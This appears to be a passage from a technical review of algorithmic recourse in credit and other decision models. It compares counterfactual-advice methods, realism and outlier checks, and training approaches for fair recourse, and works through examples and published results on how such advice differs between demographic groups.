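The table compares PAR with LiCE, an earlier method that also uses a circuit but solves an integer program for each person. Distance is the size of the recommended change, with the change in each feature divided by that feature's typical spread.

| Data | PAR: advice approved | PAR: distance | LiCE: advice approved | LiCE: distance |
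|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 98.5% | 6.4 | 92.0% | 1.7 |
| German credit | 100% | 6.0 | 99.1% | 0.5 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 99.2% | 6.3 | 6.1% | 15.2 |

PAR takes about one second per person, while LiCE takes 3 to 123 seconds. But on the German data, PAR's changes are about 13 times as large as LiCE's, which Sabu and colleagues explain by saying that realistic advice usually requires larger changes. PAR's advice scores as more probable than LiCE's on all three datasets, but the comparison is unfair because PAR's score comes from a circuit for banded features and LiCE's from one for exact values. A band that covers ten equally common incomes is ten times as probable as any one of them, so PAR would score better even if its advice were no more realistic. The comparison of the size of the changes may have a similar problem.

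Resembling a favourable case doesn't guarantee approval. When the researchers trained the network for realism without the penalty for refusals, the model approved 87% of the network's recommendations on the census data, but only 18% on Give Me Some Credit and 5% on the German data.

The other method, tractable recourse distributions, is the generator by Sabu and colleagues that draws random candidates and filters them. It starts from the circuit for favourable cases and shifts probability towards profiles near the applicant:

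p(x | x₀) = p⁺(x) · exp(−δ · d(x, x₀) − ν · m(x, x₀)) / Z

In this formula, d is the total size of the changes and m is the number of features changed. The weights δ and ν set how much each matters, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose one profile has a probability of 0.10 among favourable cases and lies at a distance of 4, and another has a probability of 0.01 and lies at a distance of 1. With ν = 0, the generator draws the first profile about twice as often as the second when δ = 0.5, and about half as often when δ = 1.

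The cost is a sum over features, so its exponential is a product, and the circuit can apply it by reweighting each feature separately. This gives the shifted distribution exactly, without retraining. The generator then clusters the candidates that pass its filters and returns the most central candidate from each cluster.

This produces more varied recommendations than LiCE does. On the census data, LiCE returned ten recommendations per person that all changed the same set of features. The new method returned four on average, covering two or three different sets. Its recommendations were far more probable under p⁺ than those from DiCE, but the circuit that computes p⁺ also generated them, so a high probability was almost guaranteed.

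The comparisons with LiCE also need caution. In this second paper, LiCE serves 100% of people on Give Me Some Credit, but in the PAR paper only 6.1% of LiCE's advice on that dataset would be approved. The two papers share two authors and use the same benchmark. Different approval thresholds may explain some of the difference. Neither paper gives results by sex, age or race, so the new method's advice could be much harder for one group to follow, even though everyone received some.

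### Flagging advice outside the data

Ali (2026), in *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse*, avoids this circularity by using one set of detectors during the search and another to evaluate the results. The deciding model is an ensemble of decision trees, and an evolutionary search looks for permitted changes that it would approve. Three detectors give each candidate a score for how unusual it is:

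- An isolation forest cuts the data at random and counts how few cuts separate the candidate from all other cases.
- The local outlier factor compares the density around the candidate with the density around its neighbours.
- The third detector uses the distance to the nearest cases.

Conformal calibration turns each score into a yes/no check. Ali scores real cases that were not used to fit the detectors and sets each detector's limit so that about 5% of them would fail. With 999 such cases, the limit is the 950th smallest score. If new cases come from the same population, each detector will wrongly flag at most 5% of them on average. The strictest version of the search accepts only candidates that pass all three checks.

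These checks reduced the share of people with a recommendation from 59.7% to 54.2% on the census data and from 92.4% to 31.8% on Give Me Some Credit.

The detectors Ali had kept out of the search rated the remaining advice as more realistic. On the census data, one of them flagged 16.3% of recommendations without the checks (about 97 of 597) and 6.6% with them (about 36 of 542). But most of this improvement came from leaving people out. Among the 541 people who got a recommendation both ways, the number of flags fell by only about 16. The other 45 or so flags disappeared because 56 people no longer received any advice.

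Ali's paired results for Give Me Some Credit are less reliable. The published shares imply that 490 people got a recommendation under all three checks, but the paired comparison includes 540.

### What a density rule does to a small group

Suppose two groups form separate clusters of the same shape, and one of them supplies 5% of the records. The density at its centre is then a nineteenth of that at the larger group's centre. If a generator recommends only profiles with at least a tenth of the larger group's peak density, it would reject even the most typical profile in the smaller group. Members of the smaller group who are refused would be advised to resemble people in the larger group, or get no advice.

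Outlier detectors can have the same effect. To test one of four data flaws in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024) created two artificial groups of 1,000 people with equal shares of true outliers, then randomly removed up to 80% of one. All four of their detectors, including an isolation forest and the local outlier factor, had fairness problems, but they differed in which flaws affected them most. *FairOD* (2020) also reports that a minority's outlier scores and flag rate rise as the difference in group size grows.

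The effect may depend on the detector. An isolation forest separates cases with random cuts, and it needs fewer cuts to separate someone who has few similar cases nearby. It may therefore flag members of a small group more often than the local outlier factor, which compares each case only with its neighbours. In Ali's results on Give Me Some Credit, the isolation forest alone reduced the share of people with a recommendation from 92.4% to 33.8%, whereas the local outlier factor alone reduced it only to 89.2%. The larger drop is worrying because small groups may have lost an unusually large share of their recommendations, but Ali doesn't report whose recommendations disappeared.

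The 5% limit is an average over everyone, so it does not protect a small group. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a detector could flag 43% of its members and 3% of everyone else, and the overall rate would still be 5%. In a mild example from Ali's census results, the isolation forest flagged 7.1% of the real people with favourable outcomes, whom recommendations are supposed to resemble.

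A density rule can also be too lenient. If two groups overlap on most features, nearly all the cases near a recommendation can come from the larger group. The rule would accept the recommendation to the 24-year-old in the earlier example, although only one of the 45 nearby applicants who were approved and repaid was in the same age group.

### Equal costs that hide a gap

Dropping the density rule does not solve the problem, because the generator can then find short routes for members of the small group through regions where the model had no training data. The table illustrates this with a made-up audit of 100 refused people from each of two groups.

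| Measure | Large group | Small group |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost without a density rule | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Share of that advice close to real cases | 90% | 40% |
| Average cost with the rule, for people who get advice | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Share who get advice with the rule | 96% | 45% |

A lender could publish either row of costs and appear fair. The gap between the groups shows only in the shares of people who get realistic advice and who get any advice at all. If the generator had sent the other 55 members of the small group to distant cases instead of returning nothing, all 100 would have had advice and the gap would have appeared in the cost.

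Gaps between groups nearly vanish under the evolutionary generator MOC. Cavus and Yardimci define distance from the training data as a measure of realism but don't include it when they compare groups, so some of the small gaps may reflect advice that is unrealistic for one group.

### Advice for applicants and evidence for auditors

The main reason to show people only realistic advice is that following unrealistic advice can leave them with a loan they can't repay. Such advice can also be insulting. Poyiadzi and colleagues give the example of a life insurance applicant with a severe disability who is told to do more sport. Advice that only reveals a flaw in the model doesn't help the applicant.

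Auditors, however, are looking for such flaws, and a realism rule can hide them. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) gives an example using a classifier of handwritten digits. Three generators each changed a picture of a nine until the classifier labelled it a seven with high confidence. One result was almost indistinguishable from the original nine, and another looked like noise added to deceive the classifier. The most convincing seven came from a generator that uses a second model, trained to represent realistic digits. An auditor who saw only that picture would not learn that the classifier also accepts a near-copy of a nine as a seven.

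The circuits in PAR and in tractable recourse distributions play the same role as that second model. Altmeyer and colleagues therefore want counterfactuals to be faithful first, meaning consistent with what the deciding model has learned, and only as realistic as that model allows. Goethals and colleagues accept unrealistic recommendations for a similar reason, since "be taller" can reveal that a model uses height as a proxy for sex.

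Asemota and Hooker's census experiment included a 33-year-old Black woman who had never married and worked as an executive for the federal government. Without a realism rule, the generator first suggested that she become 38, white, married and a "husband", with her sex unchanged. Nobody could follow this advice, but it suggests that the model relies on race and family status. With a rule that favoured changes like those in simulated careers, the generator suggested that she move to a job in transport, and the model still predicted a low income. She got no useful advice, and the result no longer pointed to race or marriage.

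The other person is a 37-year-old married white man with a high-school education. Under the same rule, he got suggestions that worked, such as getting a vocational degree and working 48 hours a week, though he would be 53 by then. Asemota and Hooker attribute the difference to the model's use of the lower average incomes of women and Black people in the data. These two selected cases illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

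### Comparing the two sets by group

Applicants and auditors need different outputs. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) describes an existing distinction between contrastive explanations, which help people understand unfairness, and consequential recommendations, which tell them how to act. A lender can produce both by running the search twice for each refused person, once with the realism rule and once without. The applicant receives the realistic advice, and the auditor receives both sets of results.

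The model, cost function and constraints on change must be the same in both runs, so that only the realism rule differs. For each group, the auditor then reports the share of people who get a recommendation, the average cost of those recommendations, and their distance from real cases, including cases from the person's own group. The auditor should also compare average costs for the people who get a recommendation in both runs, because the rule may remove the hardest cases from one group's average.

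In the table below, a gap means a difference between groups in either cost or the share of people with a recommendation.

| Gap without the realism rule | Gap with the rule | What to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Missing records near one group, or profiles that are rare in real life |
| Yes | Yes | The model's boundary, missing records and where refused people start |
| Yes | No | Short routes through empty regions that only one group can use |
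| No | No | Whether the realism rule relies on the larger group's cases |

In the first row, a lender that ran only the search with the rule would see the gap but could easily think the model's boundary caused it.

The realism check also needs care because it usually learns from the same incomplete records as the model. One remedy is to calibrate it separately for each group, so that it flags about 5% of each group's real cases. A small group may not have enough cases for this. With fewer than 19 held-out cases, conformal calibration cannot set a 5% limit, and every recommendation passes. A looser limit for a small group also lets through recommendations in regions where the model has seen few examples, so the lender should still check how reliable the model is there before giving them.

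No published study appears to have produced both sets of recommendations for the same people and compared them by protected group. Fragkathoulas and colleagues compare men and women only after excluding people without a feasible recommendation, and they relax their constraints only when testing other methods. Asemota and Hooker run the search both ways but report group differences only through their two examples. Ali comes closest, generating recommendations for the same people with and without checks and doing a paired analysis of the results. The census data in that experiment include sex and race, so comparing groups would require no new data.

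## What can be changed once bias or a data gap is confirmed?

In the made-up audit of 300 women and 300 men, adding records of women removed most of the gap that remained among similar people. If the cause had been a feature that nobody can change, the bank would have spent money on those records with little effect on the gap. The table matches each cause to a remedy, starting with changes to the data and ending with changes to the recommendations alone.

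| Confirmed cause | Remedy | Main cost | Evidence of an effect on recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few records of a group | Collect records of its members | Time and money | Mostly from removing records, not adding them |
| Outcomes missing because of past refusals | Approve some people the model would refuse | Defaults | Apparently none from real applicants |
| Features that nobody can change | Replace them with features that can change | Possibly accuracy | Little |
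| Stricter boundary for one group | Retrain the model with a different objective | Accuracy and slower training | Tests on public datasets |
| Poor search | Change the generator | Small | Tests with the model left unchanged |

### New records and outcomes

The best evidence for collecting records is still the experiment on young adults by Ustun and colleagues, but it doesn't show how many records are needed to fill a typical gap.

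Missing outcomes cost more to collect. In the earlier example, a bank refuses older reapplicants because only 36% of those on record repaid. Suppose it lends to 65 more of them to check that figure. About 42 will default if the 36% is right, and about 26 if the true repayment rate is 60%. At a loss of £2,000 per default, the test costs between £52,000 and £84,000, before any interest the bank earns. Sixty-five loans are enough to tell 36% from 60%, since the standard error is about 6 percentage points. Borrowers who default also end up with a worse credit record.

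New information about existing applicants can also help. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) argues that imprecise predictions tend to hurt groups with lower average outcomes, and proposes collecting more data about their members instead of lowering the approval threshold for them. In a made-up example, 40 of 100 applicants from one group would repay, but the bank can't tell which, so it refuses all 100 because each has only a 40% chance of repaying. A new feature then splits them into 50 people of whom 35 would repay and 50 of whom 5 would. The bank can now approve the first 50, who include 35 of the 40 repayers. The paper's argument is about error rates, and the effect on recourse depends on the feature. The other 50 people gain something to work on if the feature records regular rent payments, but not if it records something they can't change.

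### Replacing features

Ustun and colleagues suggested a replacement model that uses only recent defaults, but they don't appear to have measured recourse in it. The model may be less accurate if old defaults still predict new ones, and people with a recent default would still have to wait for it to stop counting.

Deleting a protected attribute is cheaper but can leave one sex with harder changes to make than the other, as in the German credit model. In *Realizing the Promises of Algorithmic Recourse through Reliability, Accessibility, and Fairness Principles*, Boxer and Neill (2025) explain that making recourse exactly as difficult for everyone as for their twin in the other group requires a model to ignore the protected attribute and everything it influences, which would leave few features or none in their data on law students. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* adds that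 omitting data can widen disparities by making predictions less certain.

### Training a model to offer recourse

A lender can also keep its data and features and change what it asks of the model. Ross, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *Learning Models for Actionable Recourse*, were, to their knowledge, the first to train models so that recourse is likely to exist. They adapted adversarial training, which normally teaches a model to ignore small changes in its input. At each step, that method looks for the small change that does most damage to a prediction, and penalises the model for the damage. Ross and colleagues look for the permitted change that helps the person most, and penalise the model if even that change would not get them approved:

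minimise the average of  ℓ(g(x), y) + λ · min over δ in Δ of ℓ(g(x + δ), 1)

Here g(x) is the model's score for a person, y is the true outcome, ℓ is a penalty that grows as the score moves away from its target, and Δ is the set of permitted changes. With λ = 0 this is ordinary training, and a larger λ puts more weight on recourse. Finding the best change exactly would take too long, so the method approximates it from the slope of the penalty at the person's current values.

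They then choose the approval threshold on separate records. A suitable threshold guarantees, with a chosen confidence such as 95%, that at least 95% of people are either approved or have a recommendation that works. Approving everybody would satisfy this, so they pick the suitable threshold that gives the best predictions.

The table compares ordinary training with training for recourse, before the guarantee is applied. A refused person has recourse if a gradient search found a change that would get them accepted.

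| Data | Recourse, ordinary | Recourse, new training | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 21.0% | 49.6% | 83.0% | 78.7% |
| COMPAS | 57.9% | 100% | 66.7% | 56.5% |
| Bail | 31.7% | 100% | 64.3% | 62.9% |
| German credit | 80.4% | 86.4% | 60.0% | 52.7% |

Ross and colleagues conclude that recourse improves without sacrificing performance, which is hard to reconcile with a ten-point loss of accuracy on COMPAS. Their published rates imply that the new COMPAS model gives about 98% of defendants the favourable prediction, up from about 72%. The 100% recourse rate therefore describes around 10 refused people in a test set of 500. The census result is more convincing, because both models approve about a third of people and the share of refused people with recourse still more than doubles. Adding the guarantee on the census data raised the share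 of people who were approved or had recourse to 97.4%, but lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.636 to 0.526.

A guarantee of recourse is useful only if people can actually make the changes it permits. For COMPAS, the only feature allowed to change was the number of prior crimes, and one defendant's recommendation was to reduce it from 2 to 0.667. Ross and colleagues reason that people can wait and reapply, but waiting does not remove a crime unless the record expires. Training with such permitted changes can raise the reported recourse rate while making the model rely more on a feature nobody can change.

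The loss also has no term for differences between groups. Ross and colleagues compared white and non-white people and found that the new training did not widen the difference in the share who were approved or had recourse. On the census data, the training narrowed or reversed the difference. This was a side effect, so another dataset might show the opposite.

### Accuracy, access and equal cost together

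Boxer and Neill, at New York University, put the groups into the loss. They start with a score between 0 and 1 for each person:

- b(x) = 0 if the model approves the person.
- b(x) = (e^(c/λ) − 1) / (e^(c/λ) + 1) if it refuses them and their recommendation costs c.
- b(x) = 1 if it refuses them and no recommendation exists.

With the paper's setting of λ = 0.1, a cost of 0.05 gives a score of 0.24 and a cost of 0.2 gives 0.76. People without recourse count as the worst case instead of being left out of the average. A second score, e(x) = max(b(x) − b(x′), 0), compares each person x with x′, their twin in the other group. It counts only disadvantages, so a man whose sex helps him scores zero.

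The model minimises the sum of four terms:

- Errors: (β₁ + ε) · FPR + β₂ · FNR
- Access and cost: β₃ · b̄₁ + β₄ · b̄₀
- Disadvantage against the twin: β₅ · ē₁ + β₆ · ē₀
- Imbalance between groups: β₇ · |ē₁(A) − ē₁(B)| + β₈ · |ē₀(A) − ē₀(B)|

FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people with a bad outcome whom the model approves, and FNR is the false negative rate. A bar means an average over everyone with a good outcome (subscript 1) or a bad one (subscript 0). A and B are the two groups. The weights β set the priorities, and the small extra weight ε stops the model from lowering the other terms by approving people who will default.

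Every evaluation of this loss requires a new recommendation for each refused person. Boxer and Neill therefore nudge all the model's parameters at random, measure how the loss changes, and repeat this with fresh starts for 12 hours per model. The table shows averages over 50 runs. Balanced error is the average of FPR and FNR, so random guessing gives 50%.

| Data and training | Balanced error | Refused people with a recommendation | Group gap in that share | Average cost | Group gap in cost |
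|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated mortgages, ordinary | 51.4% | 65.3% | 20.3 points | 0.089 | 0.026 |
| Simulated mortgages, all four terms | 51.1% | 99.9% | 0.1 points | 0.058 | 0.007 |
| German credit, ordinary | 40.8% | 97.5% | 1.4 points | 0.083 | 0.018 |
| German credit, all four terms | 42.9% | 99.3% | 0.5 points | 0.055 | 0.007 |
| Law students, ordinary | 41.4% | 76.6% | 50.7 points | 0.194 | 0.298 |
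| Law students, equal cost only | 41.9% | 68.1% | 93.1 points | 0.149 | 0.343 |
| Law students, all four terms | 45.0% | 100% | 0 points | 0.119 | 0.018 |

The "equal cost only" row shows a weakness in the older approach of Gupta and colleagues. Among the law students, that approach produced a model under which nearly everyone refused in one racial group received a recommendation, while almost nobody refused in the other group did. The cost comparison could not detect this disparity because it leaves out people who have no recommendation.

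The gains from the new loss function are large, but the models predict poorly. The mortgage models do no better than chance, and the last law model is close to chance. A lender gives up little accuracy by moving a boundary that hardly separates good risks from bad, but could give up more with a model that predicts well. The models were also tiny, with four input features, and the method needs a causal model and a protected attribute with only two values.

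A test of the separate terms suggests that, in this dataset, most of the lost accuracy came from making cost more equal between groups, and very little from giving more people a recommendation. With only the error and access terms, 98.5% of refused law students had a recommendation, at a balanced error of 41.7%, almost the same as with ordinary training. But the group gap in cost was still 0.215.

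### Why equal cost is a poor goal

Barrainkua and colleagues argue that recourse can be unfair even when everyone has it and the average effort is equal across groups. In their example, a model refuses 100 people from one group and 1,000 from another group of the same size. If the average effort per refused person is the same, the usual comparison shows no disparity, although the second group must make ten times as much effort in total. Averages also leave out time. *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (2024) accounts for it by simulating how long each group takes to get a favourable outcome.

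Their alternative rests on a simple observation: approved people have nothing to change, so their cost is zero. Averaging over a whole group therefore gives

C = (average cost for refused members) × (1 − acceptance rate)

and averaging only over members who would have a good outcome gives

B = (average cost for wrongly refused members) × (1 − true positive rate)

B is the social burden, essentially the measure that CounterFair uses. The two formulas link recourse to the standard fairness tests for classifiers, which compare acceptance rates or true positive rates. Passing those tests equalises only the second factor. If the true positive rate is 80% in both groups, but the average recourse cost for wrongly refused people is 2 in one and 5 in the other, the social burdens are 0.4 and 1.0.

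A model can also score better on a target of equal cost by treating one group worse. Suppose a bank approves anyone with savings of at least £5,000, and each of two groups has ten people who would repay. In group A, four have savings of £3,000, £4,000, £5,000 and £6,000. In group B, four have £1,000, £2,000, £3,000 and £4,000. Everyone else has at least £7,000.

| Rule | Wrongly refused, A and B | Average cost, A and B | Social burden, A and B |
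|---|---|---|---|
| £5,000 for everyone | 2 and 4 | £1,500 and £2,500 | £300 and £1,000 |
| £7,000 for A, £5,000 for B | 4 and 4 | £2,500 and £2,500 | £1,000 and £1,000 |
| £4,000 for everyone | 1 and 3 | £1,000 and £2,000 | £100 and £600 |

The second rule closes the gap completely, but two more people in group A lose their loans, two others have to save £2,000 more than before, and nobody in group B benefits. The third rule helps people in both groups, though the bank would probably also approve more people who default. The gap in average cost is still £1,000, so by that measure the third rule achieves nothing.

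Barrainkua and colleagues saw a similar result when they applied a standard correction that flips some of a model's decisions until the groups' true positive rates match. In the census data, it closed the gap between men and women by reducing both rates to zero. The social burden of the worse-off group rose from 4.73 to an average of 24.46, with very large variation between runs.

### Lowering the worst group's burden

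They recommend reducing the social burden of whichever group has the highest, and their training method, MISOB, aims to do this:

1. It trains the model in the usual way for a few rounds.
2. For each person with a good recorded outcome whom the model refuses, it asks a generator for the cost of recourse, bᵢ. Everyone else gets bᵢ = 0.
3. It gives each record the weight wᵢ = 1 + α · N · bᵢ / Σⱼ bⱼ, where N is the number of records.
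4. It trains the model further with these weights, then repeats steps 2 and 3.

With α = 0.3 and 1,000 records, someone who carries 1% of the total burden gets a weight of 4, and someone with no burden gets 1. MISOB never uses race or sex, unlike ordinary reweighting by group, which widened the distance gap in the benchmark by Cavus and Yardimci.

The table shows results for a neural network on the census data, with a generator that searches in growing spheres around each person.

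| Groups compared | Worst social burden, ordinary | Worst social burden, MISOB | Gap, ordinary | Gap, MISOB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 4.56 | 3.01 | 0.03 | 0.85 |
| Sex | 4.73 | 2.59 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Race and sex combined | 5.13 | 3.37 | 1.79 | 1.32 |

Accuracy was 82%, compared with 81% for ordinary training. Across three generators and these three ways of forming groups, the worst burden fell by 27% to 45%, while the gap grew in six of the nine cases. A wider gap can be acceptable, as the first row shows. Every racial group had a burden of about 4.5 before MISOB, and afterwards the burdens ranged from about 2.2 to 3.0. Every group was better off, but an auditor who looked only at the gap would have preferred the old model.

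Most of the improvement seems to come from fewer wrongful refusals. In the comparison by race, the lowest true positive rate rose from 27% to 52%, so the share of qualified people refused fell by about a third. The worst burden also fell by about a third. The people the model still wrongly refuses probably face changes about as hard as before.

The results for the German data are too noisy to add much evidence. The worst burden fell from 30.92 to 13.78 with the same generator, but the standard deviations were 61 and 39. MISOB gives no extra weight to repayers whose outcomes nobody recorded, so it cannot correct a selective labels problem. It also isn't designed to help people whom the model correctly refuses, although they too need to know what to change.

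### Fairer recommendations from the same model

Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Recourse for All*, leave the model fixed and change only the advice. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward, to compile a list of up to five changes. Each refused person then takes the smallest change on the list that works for them. One version of the reward is

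C₀ · (s₁ + s₂)/2 + C₁ · k − C₂ · |s₁ − s₂| − C₃ · d

where s₁ and s₂ are the shares of the two groups that can succeed, k is the number of useful changes on the list, d is the average size of the changes, and the weights C set priorities. Another version rewards the program for giving both groups the same number of options, counting only changes that work for at least 60% of a group. A hybrid adds the two rewards together.

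With the hybrid reward, 99% of one racial group and 100% of the other in the census data could succeed. The shares were 85% for men and 86% for women in data on Alzheimer's disease, and 98% for men and 92% for women for a criminal justice risk score. But DiCE, which has no fairness term, reached 100% for both groups in the first two datasets, so there was no gap in success to close. The new method's advantage on those datasets was that it required smaller changes, with an average distance of 0.08 on the census data compared with about 0.25 for DiCE.

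The method also aims to give similar people similar advice, but Ezzeddine and colleagues don't measure how much the advice differs between similar people. They measure only how many individuals succeed when they choose for themselves. Some of the changes are also unattainable. In the criminal justice data, for example, age at latest arrest is treated as a feature people can change, but they could raise it only by getting arrested again.

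Because the model stays the same, its rule can still be unequal even when the advice is equal. Suppose a model approves men with savings of £3,000 and women with £5,000. The men it refuses have between £1,000 and £2,999, and the women between £3,000 and £4,999. "Save another £2,000" works for all of them, so both groups have the same success rate, the same number of options and the same cost. Yet the model would approve every refused woman if she were a man with the same savings.

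Ezzeddine and colleagues call this danger fairwashing and first train their models to keep group differences in approvals and errors below 10 percentage points. That helps, but it may not catch the rule in the example. If women at this bank have £2,000 more in savings than men at every level of the distribution, approval rates will match. Error rates could still reveal the stricter rule if the bank knows which of the refused women would have repaid.

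Better advice does little for a data gap either. Some people will follow it and get loans, but the bank's new records will cover only people who have already saved the extra £2,000. The bank still won't know whether they would have repaid without those savings. Better advice also can't help people with a fixed prediction. Changing only the advice is the right fix when the audit has traced the gap to the generator.

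### Causes outside the model

Recommendations can still differ in quality between groups when the data, the model and the generator are all sound. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) examines this with partly simulated loan data in which people differ in what they are able to change. Race did not affect the other features or the outcome, but when it determined which features people could change, some groups got recommendations that were less realistic and took more effort to follow.

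Retraining could narrow such a gap by making the model rely on features the disadvantaged group can change, but those features may predict repayment poorly. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* criticises equalising distances partly because that approach treats changing the model as the only remedy. A lender or a government could instead make the recommended change easier. If a bank matched savings pound for pound, an applicant who needs another £2,000 would have to save only £1,000. Unlike a lower cut-off, this would also leave her with more money to repay the loan.
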